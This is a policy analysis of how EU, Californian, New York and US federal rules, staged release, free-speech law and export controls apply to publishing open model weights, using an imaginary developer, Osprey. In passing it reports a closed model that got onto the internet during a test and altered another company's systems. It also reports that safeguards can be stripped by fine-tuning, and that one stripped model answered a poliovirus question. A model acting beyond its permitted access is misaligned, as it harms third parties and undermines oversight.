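The rule makes sense for capabilities, since a very large training run will usually change what a model can do, but much less sense for safeguards. Someone can train Osprey's model to stop refusing dangerous requests with a tiny fraction of the original compute, and publish the result without becoming a provider. Capabilities can also change with little compute. In Erben and colleagues' study, a small model improved sharply at mathematics after a little fine-tuning.

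A much lower threshold, though, would turn thousands of hobbyists and small companies into providers, most of them harmless and some of them anonymous. The one-third rule is only "indicative", so the Commission could still argue that a small modification had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. The Commission would have a stronger case if the guidelines treated deliberate removal of safeguards as a separate case, regardless of compute.

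For now, the original developer seems to be responsible for anticipating the effects of small modifications. The Commission justifies the rule partly by arguing that Osprey cannot reasonably foresee the effects of very large modifications, which implies that Osprey should foresee the effects of many smaller ones.

### The Code of Practice and open weights

A provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross 10^25 FLOP of training compute, which can happen before training finishes. The provider may argue that its model isn't among the most advanced and so poses no systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines rule out safeguards as grounds for an exemption, and the provider's duties continue while the Commission decides.

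Article 55 then requires Osprey to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out the details, in a safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, the chairs say they assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. A company that doesn't sign the code must show that it complies in some other way, and can expect more requests for information. Meta, the developer of Llama, declined to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

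The Code has no separate track for open weights, but several of its measures depend on how a developer releases its model:

- **Accepting the risk.** A signatory goes ahead with a release only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin. It must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached.
- **Safeguards.** These must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to distribute the model. One of the Code's examples is to keep the weights private at first.
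- **Security.** The duty to protect the weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them. It also doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one already available to download.
- **Outside testing.** Independent evaluators need access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights is one accepted way to provide access.

The measure on safeguards is the hardest for Osprey. No known safeguard reliably survives fine-tuning by a determined team, so a strict reading would stop any open release whose safety depended on the model's refusals. A lenient reading would make the requirement almost meaningless. Under the Code, this problem is avoided only for models that would be acceptable without refusals, either because their capabilities are too low or because developers removed the dangerous knowledge from the training data. The decision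 to publish therefore depends mostly on the tests of what a modified model can do and on where Osprey has set its own tiers.

The Code's copyright provisions adjust more explicitly to open releases. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, closed developers prohibit infringement in their terms of use, while open-source developers have to warn users about it in the model's documentation.

### Enforcement since August 2026

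The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Osprey, 3% would be $27 million. Models on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, have until August 2027 to comply.

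The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman was asked about incidents with OpenAI's agents and warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as reported in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have recalled a general-purpose model or fined a provider.

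The European Commission may struggle to do more than react to problems. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began. Kumar and Manning forecast that it could have dozens of models to oversee. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. The Commission has since opened channels for complaints from the public and from companies that build on models, and one for whistleblowers.

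### California's vetoed bill and the shutdown problem

In 2024, California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, but it did not become law. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, the developer would have had to build the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown".

Critics read early drafts as requiring a developer to be able to shut down every copy of its model, which would have made open weights impossible. Before passing the bill, legislators narrowed the duty to training runs, models and modified versions that the developer controlled. Osprey would have had to be able to shut down the model on its own servers, but not copies that other people ran on their machines.

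SB 1047's treatment of modified copies was a bigger difficulty for open-weight developers. A developer had to take reasonable care to prevent its model, and "derivatives" of it, from causing or materially enabling critical harms such as mass casualties. A fine-tuned copy remained a derivative unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, in which case whoever did the fine-tuning became the developer of a new model.

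Suppose one team fine-tunes Osprey's model with 2 × 10^25 operations, and another spends $28 million to fine-tune it with 4 × 10^25. Under SB 1047, Osprey would have kept the duties for the first team's version, while the second team would have taken over the duties for its own. Under the EU's one-third rule, neither team becomes a provider.

California's SB 1047 would have placed responsibility on the developer that decides whether to publish a model's weights, which is the only decision that controls all later copies. But the developer would also have been responsible for modifications it could neither see nor stop. Because nobody knew what a court would consider reasonable care, an open-weight developer might well have decided not to release its weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense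 of security about smaller ones.

### SB 53 in force

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. It does not impose a shutdown duty, ban risky releases or exempt open models.

Under California's law, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts to train a model that will cross the threshold of 10^26 operations (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Those that also meet the $500 million revenue test are "large frontier developers" and have further duties. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether the legislature should update these definitions.

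Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the report covers basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must add its assessment of catastrophic risks and say whether outside evaluators took part. It must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. A developer under that rule that withdrew its policy, as DeepSeek did, would have to publish a replacement and its reasons.

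*California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It excludes risks from information that people could already find in a similar form outside AI models. This is a version of the marginal risk test that uses books and websites as the baseline. Other open-weight models are not part of that baseline, so a developer couldn't excuse its model's advice on weapons by pointing to a rival's release.

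Frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators weakened the bill to meet objections by removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

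California's law requires Osprey to provide a framework, a full transparency report and incident reports, but requires none of these from Wren. A company with Osprey's model and Wren's revenue would have to provide the shorter transparency report and the incident reports. Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's compute threshold but below California's. Someone who fine-tunes Osprey's published model doesn't become a frontier developer under California's statute, because that status depends on the compute that person used.

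### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a rule that could have stopped an open release.

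Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators change it. She objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It replaces much of the text with California's, which contains no ban on deployment. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amended version defines large developers by revenue instead of compute.

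New York's RAISE Act still differs from California's law in a few ways. Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. New York exempts academic institutions and California does not, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. The New York law also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules, so developers' duties could grow without another vote by the legislature.

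The Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A closed developer could in principle block customers in the state, but Osprey can't once its weights are public, because anyone there can download and run them. Osprey will therefore have to comply from January, while Wren again has no duties.

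### Federal pre-emption

Congress could replace both state laws, since a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law. An executive order has less power. President Trump signed one on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order didn't repeal SB 53 or stop New York from amending the RAISE Act three months later.

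Two proposals in Congress would go further. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would block state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither appears to have become law by early December, so SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act is still due to take effect in January.

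The case for a single national rule is unusually strong for open weights, because a published file crosses state lines immediately and no state can limit a release to its own residents. But if Congress blocked the state laws before agreeing on federal duties, Osprey would owe safety disclosures in Europe and none at home. New York's law already allows a milder approach, in which the state can accept federal rules in place of its own incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

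### Which duties a developer can still meet

Many of these duties assume that the developer keeps some control of its model. Publication affects them very differently.

| Duty | What Osprey can do after publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Documentation, training summary, copyright policy | Everything, since these depend on its own records |
| Testing and risk assessment | Continue, but the results can't affect copies already downloaded |
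| Protecting the weights from theft | Nothing useful for the published model |
| Improving safeguards | Publish a better version, which users may ignore |
| Monitoring use | Watch its own hosted service and public sources |
| Reporting incidents | Report those it hears about |
| Withdrawal or recall | Remove its own downloads and ask others to do the same |
| Shutdown | Switch off the copies it hosts |

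The security duties in these laws already apply only to weights that have not been released. The Code ends the duty once the weights are published, and SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they secure "unreleased" weights against theft.

Incident reporting is more complicated. Suppose a criminal group fine-tunes Osprey's model, renames it and uses it to break into a hospital network. The Code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, starting when it learns that its model was involved. Osprey has no logs of the attack and may not learn of its model's role for months, if ever. It could meet every deadline and still report the attack long after it happened.

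The Code includes measures meant to make up for this. Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, research papers and social media, and to tell users and downstream developers how to report problems. Their suggestions for monitoring include watching software repositories and known malware for signs of a model's use. An open-weight developer can do all of this, but Samwald and colleagues also ask for an analysis of the incident's causes, including the attackers' inputs. Osprey could provide that only if investigators recovered the data from the attackers' machines or the victim's.

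Late reports can still show defenders what to look for, help other developers decide what to publish, and give officials evidence for lowering a threshold. They are less useful to people exposed to the model already in circulation, because attackers could keep running their copy even if the Commission ordered a recall.

The assessment before publication therefore matters much more for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Osprey can't correct a mistake by tightening its filters later, so it needs a wider safety margin at the start. The Code says the margin should allow for later gains in capability and for people getting around safeguards, but it leaves the size to the developer. SB 53 requires Osprey to follow its own framework, so Osprey could publish if that framework set permissive limits.

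Wren has no duty under any of these laws to test its model for dangerous capabilities before publishing it. That is reasonable if the model is as limited as its training compute suggests. If Wren has distilled a stronger model and come close to Osprey's abilities, the Commission could designate its model as a systemic risk. But it would probably do so only after the weights were public, when Wren could no longer meet the most important duties.

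## Government review, licensing and staged release

None of the laws in Europe, California or New York requires a developer to get official approval before publishing weights. A government that wants to be involved before publication can ask for notice, invite or require tests, or require a licence. Officials may test the model under most of these arrangements, but the arrangements differ in what officials can do if a test goes badly.

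### From notice to a licence

Suppose Osprey, the imaginary company whose model is above every compute threshold, plans to publish its weights on 1 March. Under a notice rule, it only has to tell officials the date and some basic facts. They can warn hospitals and banks to prepare, but they can't examine the model or postpone the release. With voluntary testing, officials can examine the model if Osprey agrees, and Osprey can publish the weights regardless of the results. With mandatory testing, Osprey breaks the law if it publishes an untested model, but a bad result does not in itself stop the release. Under a licensing rule, Osprey can't publish until officials approve. They can refuse, or attach conditions such as requiring six months of hosted access before the weights are released.

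| Arrangement | Can officials test the model? | Can Osprey publish after a bad result? | If officials have done nothing by 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | No | There is no official test | Osprey publishes |
| Voluntary testing | If Osprey agrees | Yes | Osprey publishes |
| Mandatory testing | Yes | Yes, unless another law prevents it | Osprey waits for the test |
| Licence | Yes | No | Osprey waits for approval |

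A government can also give itself a veto, which lets Osprey publish unless officials object by a deadline. The Senate bill under negotiation in September, which includes a power to block unsafe models, could work this way. The European Commission can test a model and order its recall, but it doesn't approve models before release.

The difference between a licence and a veto matters most when the review office is short of staff. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, developers will release about 32 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Suppose a government reviews all of them with two teams, and each team needs a month per model. The office finishes 24 reviews in the year, leaving eight models unreviewed. Under a licence, the next applicant waits four months for its review to start. By the shorter estimates, open-weight models take about that long to catch up with closed ones.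 Under a veto with a one-month deadline, there is no queue, but a quarter of the models are released without review.

Advance notice to officials is probably underrated. It puts almost no burden on the developer, doesn't require anyone to judge how dangerous the model is, and gives defenders some time to prepare. But officials learn only what the developer tells them, and the developer may not know what its model can do.

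### The June order

The United States has chosen voluntary testing. In May 2026 CAISI, the government's testing centre, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models for national security risks. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June, then brought in the intelligence agencies.

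Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", based on classified tests. Other agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the industry. The framework lets a developer ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to the model, and help choose "trusted partners" that will use it early to protect important systems. A model dangerous only in biology would not be covered.

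The government's access lasts for up to 30 days before the date when the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A developer that publishes weights without first sharing them with partners has no such date, and the order doesn't specify how the period would apply.

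The order also prohibits using its section on model releases to require a licence or permit for developing, publishing or distributing models. A future president could replace the order, but as written it gives officials no power to stop Osprey.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the start of August and went through it with leading companies on 4 August. They have not published it, so most public information about it comes from anonymous sources. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and SpaceX might not. The next day, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) published a similar account in the POLITICO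 article *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, citing three people familiar with the policy. The exemption is fairly credible because two news organisations reported it, though they may share sources.

A company and the White House could interpret "state of the art" differently, and Ramkumar reports that this may cause confusion about which models qualify. The interpretation also affects whether open-weight models qualify. They will reach a fixed level of ability some months after closed models, but if the phrase refers to the best models at the time, they may never qualify, even when they can do everything that a closed model could do when officials reviewed it.

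In practice, the review may be less voluntary than the order suggests. Executives told Ramkumar that skipping it would be risky, especially if safety concerns came up afterwards, and OpenAI delayed its newest models while officials completed the framework. In June the government had already used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Conner also asks which models it covers and whether a company in the programme may still share models with foreign governments. The answer to the question about sharing could affect Britain's AISI, which tests American models.

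The label slightly overstates the case, since a company can still refuse and risk the consequences. But a company that feels unable to refuse bears the burdens of a licence without the protections that usually come with one, such as published standards and a right of appeal.

In September, more than two dozen organisations from left and right asked Trump to publish the framework. In a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, they accepted that parts may need to stay secret, but warned that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies and put smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials had generally left such labs out of the discussions, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued to obtain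 the document. The framework was still secret when Conner wrote in mid-October, and appears to be so in early December.

The exemption partly addresses the letter's concern, because labs that publish weights don't have to pass the review. But seeing the standards would still help open-source labs test their own models and know what to expect if a later version of the framework covered them.

### The September accord

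On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised internal controls, an independent auditor to check that they work, and a board committee to study the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open turning these steps into law later.

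Trump also signed an executive order that day on America.gov, a government website with an AI chatbot. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), he told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Neither step seems to change the rules for releasing a model.

In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form a safety team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a first board committee meeting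 on compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The accord is a poor fit for open weights. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A company can monitor that only when the model runs on its own servers. Amazon, which published the best American open-weight model in December, hasn't signed the accord, and neither have the Chinese labs. Still, Nvidia publishes weights and Meta plans to, so their auditors could usefully check what tests each company ran before publishing a model.

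### Should open weights be exempt?

The White House has not explained the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons: a safety review would do little because anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and the administration wants American companies to publish more open models to compete with Chinese ones. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in an interview that the administration is "extremely interested" in ways to build American open source.

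The June order is about capabilities, so the point about safeguards is not a good objection to it, as it would be to a review of safeguards. A model that is good at hacking is still good at it after someone has removed its refusals. If anything, weak safeguards make a test of capabilities more important, because they do less to prevent misuse. Officials can also do the most with the result before publication, when they could use a month's warning to find and repair the flaws that the model is about to make easy to find.

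MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, makes the general case for review, arguing that publishing weights is a business decision that does not remove a model's risks. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a security test because an outside contractor had set up the test wrongly, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this in August, weeks after putting the model on sale. MacCarthy sees no sense in testing version 1.2, whose weights Meta planned to publish, less rigorously than the closed version.

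MacCarthy also replies to the point about safeguards, but less convincingly. He argues that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, by fine-tuning them through the developer's service or by distilling them. That is true, but the developer of a closed model can still close the user's account. MacCarthy himself reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus, and that the model answered. The case for review requires only that a test can reveal something worth knowing before release, whether or not open and closed models are equally easy to abuse.

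The other reason for the exemption is to encourage American open models, and its strength depends on how much a review would discourage developers from releasing them. A thirty-day delay would matter little to Nvidia or Meta. It may matter a lot to a start-up without staff who can handle classified results, particularly if a rival abroad is about to publish. But the administration's support for open models may be weaker than it sounds. In August, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-weight AI was missing from the White House's list of 15 technologies critical to national security. This is only weak evidence, because a list of technologies need not mention every way of distributing them.

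Both sides also tend to overlook how little the exemption does at present. The review covers only models with leading hacking abilities, and in December the best American open-weight model was about six months behind the best public closed one. Most open releases would therefore avoid review even without the exemption. The exemption will begin to matter when an American company wants to publish the weights of a frontier model, which is the release officials would most want to see in advance. Dropping the exemption and relying on the capability threshold would be more sensible. Small developers would be as free as they are now, and the few developers affected would face a month's delay.

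A government could also select developers, rather than models, for review. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) recommended this in a May letter because a system's abilities now depend on the tools and computing power around a model as well as on the model itself. A company under review would have to show officials both its open and closed models. This would close the gap for Meta, but it could miss a little-known lab that publishes a very capable model.

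### What to do after a failed review

A review has limited force if failing it has no consequences. MacCarthy wants Congress to make reviews mandatory and to ban models that fail. He quotes the journalist Tony Peng making the usual objection, that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy answers that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material knowing that some people will break the law. Most people would look for banned weights on a site such as Hugging Face or rent computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, and American law can reach all of these.

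The comparison with guns is weak, since a gun can't be copied, but the argument about computers is stronger, because few criminals own the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3. A small model can run on a laptop, where no cloud company sees it, so a ban would work best on the largest models, at least until someone distilled them into smaller ones. It would also work much better before publication than after, and better on American developers than on foreign ones. MacCarthy acknowledges the problem with foreign developers and looks to an agreement with China to solve it.

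The decision to review models is separate from the decision to ban them. A government could test open-weight models and publish warnings for years without banning any of them, and it would learn how often a ban would have been justified.

### Staged release, step by step

Officials who think a model is too risky to publish today can ask for a staged release instead of refusing outright. The developer then widens access in steps and looks at the evidence before each one. The early steps are forms of structured access, in which people can use the model for agreed purposes without getting unrestricted weights. The June order already contains the start of such a sequence, because the government sees a covered model first, then the trusted partners, and later everyone else.

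| Step | What the developer can learn | Who can check | How the model or its abilities can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | How people use and abuse the model with filters on | The developer, and anyone it gives its records to | Hackers steal the weights, or rivals train on the outputs |
| Vetted researchers | What the model can do without filters or after harmful fine-tuning | Outside researchers and government testers | Someone shares an account or publishes a method of attack |
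| Controlled download | How the model works on other people's machines, and how well they guard it | The approved users, and inspectors who visit them | One user loses the file or passes it on |
| Open weights | What people build with it, and what harm they report | Anyone | The file is already public |

Hosted access provides the most data, since the developer sees millions of real requests, including attempts at misuse. This data is not the most relevant, however, because users know that the developer may be watching, and someone planning a serious attack has good reason to wait until they can download the weights.

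A period without detected misuse also provides little evidence about rare harms. If a developer finds no serious misuse in 300,000 randomly chosen sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 100,000 (with no cases in n trials, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n). At that rate, 50 million sessions with the published model would include about 500 cases of serious misuse. This calculation assumes that the developer recognises misuse when it sees it.

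Vetted researchers can fill much of this gap by attacking the model. They can fine-tune it for harm on the developer's machines, as OpenAI's own staff did with gpt-oss, so the weights can stay with the developer. These tests produce the evidence most relevant to the decision to publish, and they can involve people with no stake in the release. A government institute is well suited to the work because it can compare the results with those for other companies' models. The researchers' approval means less if the developer chooses them and can block what they publish.

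Controlled download is a bigger jump than its place in the sequence suggests, because it puts the file on machines that the developer doesn't run. Suppose each approved user has a 1% chance of leaking the weights during the trial, independently of the others. With n users, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.99^n

If each approved user independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten users and 39% with 50. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online about a week later. Marking each copy lets the developer trace a leak and may make users more careful, but it doesn't undo the leak. For many purposes, it is better to let approved users work with the weights on a secure server from which they can't copy them.

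A developer should not start controlled downloads unless it could accept full publication of the weights. The step is still useful preparation, because security firms can adapt the model to their own systems and begin repairs while most attackers don't yet have it.

A risk-management profile for general-purpose AI from the University of California, Berkeley, recommends a similar order. It says developers that intend to publish weights should first offer hosted or structured access, and publish only after enough time has passed without substantial harm emerging. It also advises the longest and deepest testing for the most capable models. Deciding how much time is enough is hard. Z.ai allowed only two weeks for GLM-5.3.

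A government could improve on this by asking the developer to state beforehand which results would stop the next step. Osprey's developer could commit to moving from hosted access to controlled download only if the model stays below a fixed hacking score after two independent teams have fine-tuned it. It could commit to full publication only after software companies have repaired nine in ten of the serious flaws the model found. Without such conditions, the steps only delay the release.

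Staged release has drawbacks that its supporters can underrate. Early users gain an advantage over competitors, and large established firms are the easiest to vet, so a university or a small hospital may have to wait until the last stage. A developer may also stop partway and keep a model on its servers for commercial reasons while calling this caution. A deadline for each decision would help with both problems, though moving to the next stage automatically would be unwise when the evidence is bad.

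### Are model weights speech?

In the United States, a mandatory licence would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power over speech. American courts are most suspicious of "prior restraint", meaning rules that block publication in advance instead of punishing harm afterwards. A licence for weights would be a prior restraint on speech only if publishing a file of numbers counts as speech.

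The closest precedent is the US government's treatment of encryption software as a weapon for export purposes in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written, and officials told him he needed a licence. He sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion, no firm deadline and too little supervision by judges.

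The judges' reasoning relied on the fact that people read and write source code. They did not hold that all software is expressive, so the ruling is narrower than it sounds when cited, as it often is, as proof that code is speech. The full appeals court then agreed to rehear the case, which withdrew the panel's decision, so the decision binds no court, though it remains influential. The government loosened its rules in 2000, and the case ended without a final ruling on the question.

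Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights differ from source code because they work mainly as instructions for a machine. For example, the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 are 1.56 terabytes of numbers, which people use to run the model, not to learn the company's views. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights.

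An essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to the strongest protection. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering a model's outputs. He argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that AI companies make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails.

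Barthold's argument about editorial choices would be strong against a law that told Osprey which political opinions its model may express. It is weaker against a law that delays publication because the model can break into hospital networks, since that law has nothing to do with Osprey's opinions. His argument about listeners is also weaker if people can still use the model through hosted access. They could not change it or run it privately, but they could still read its output.

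Rozenshtein's argument also has a gap, because some researchers do study weights, and for them publishing weights conveys information roughly as Bernstein's code did. But they are a tiny share of the people who download a popular model, and a licence could include an exception for research on a secure server.

Several lawyers take a middle position. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that AI outputs are not protected speech in themselves, but that courts should give some protection to tools that help people speak and listen, as they do with loudspeakers. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional, but does not conclude that safety laws in general are. This middle view seems the most plausible, but no court has settled the question for weights.

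If model weights are fully protected speech and a law restricts them because of what they express, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. If the law is aimed at what the weights do, a court would probably require only an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and a burden not much larger than the law's purpose needs. A licensing requirement limited to models that exceed a measured threshold for hacking or biological weapons capabilities has a fair chance of surviving the second test and some chance of surviving the first. Requiring a licence for every model above a compute threshold would be much harder to defend, because it would also stop many harmless models.

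### Building a licence that could survive in court

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that legislators should include First Amendment protections in any licensing system without waiting for an answer. This looks like a precaution with little downside. If a court later decided that weights are speech, a system without such protections could be struck down, perhaps in the middle of a dispute over a dangerous release. If the court decided otherwise, developers would still have had a fairer process. Mark and Scher offer some support for this approach because they classify restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint, even though they doubt that weights are protected.

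Courts have long required safeguards when officials license speech. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court held that the censor must decide within a short fixed time and that, to stop a film, it must go to court and prove its case. That court must also rule promptly. Other cases require clear standards, so that officials can't refuse a licence simply because they dislike the applicant.

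A licence along these lines might work as follows for Osprey. The law names the dangerous abilities, and the agency publishes the threshold, keeping only the test questions secret. Osprey applies on 1 February, and the agency has 30 days to respond. If the agency does nothing, Osprey may publish on 3 March. If it objects, it has to ask a judge for an order and show that the model, or a version someone could easily make from it, exceeds the threshold. The weights stay private during a short hearing, and the judge can review classified evidence in private.

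This is the veto described earlier with a judge added, so an understaffed agency would again miss its deadline. A government could allow one short extension for models that an initial test had flagged. It could also require developers to hand over the model during training, so that most of the testing is finished before the 30 days begin.

The present American framework would do badly by these standards if Congress made it compulsory without changing it, because the threshold is classified, the rest of the document is unpublished, and no court has an obvious role. The constitutional problem is smaller while the framework is voluntary, but it remains. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not use threats to coerce private parties into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. A developer that gave up a release after a threat might try to rely on that case,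 but it would first have to persuade a court that the release was speech.

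## Export controls and limits on foreign models

A general licence for publishing weights would be new in the United States, but the government has licensed exports for decades. Export controls restrict the movement of goods, technology and information across borders (Cremean, 2026). They work better on chips than on files that anyone can download. Officials have nonetheless used them against American models and have considered them, along with other measures, against Chinese ones.

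### How an export control works

The Commerce Department keeps a list of sensitive items and gives each type a code, called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). A company that wants to send a listed item to a country covered by the item's code usually has to apply for a licence, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can grant, limit or refuse. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations it considers a security risk. Americans generally need a licence to send these organisations anything the export rules cover, even goods that other foreigners can buy freely.

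If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague, American law can treat that as an export to China, even if the technology never leaves the United States.

Export controls mostly exempt published information. They generally stop applying to technology or software once someone has made it available to the public without limits on redistribution, for example by posting it on an open website. Requiring a license for information that any foreigner can look up would achieve little, and Bernstein's lawsuit over encryption code showed the constitutional risk of doing so. But for model weights, the exemption means that a developer can end the control by publishing them.

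### The abandoned rule on closed weights

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It mainly concerned chips, but it also proposed extending export controls to model weights, as Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes. A new code, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while published weights were exempt. Developers would have needed a licence to send the covered weights to most of the world, with exceptions for companies from close allies.

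Osprey's model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The company would have needed a licence to send the weights to one customer in India, but not to post them on Hugging Face, where that customer and everyone else could download them.

Exempting published weights from the licence requirement seems to defeat the aim of keeping them from rivals. The department did so because it judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. Nobody had yet published a model known to exceed the threshold, and the largest well-known published model, Llama 3.1 405B, had used less than half as much compute. The department also had little reason to fear that a company would give away a model that cost $70 million or more in computing just to avoid a licence application.

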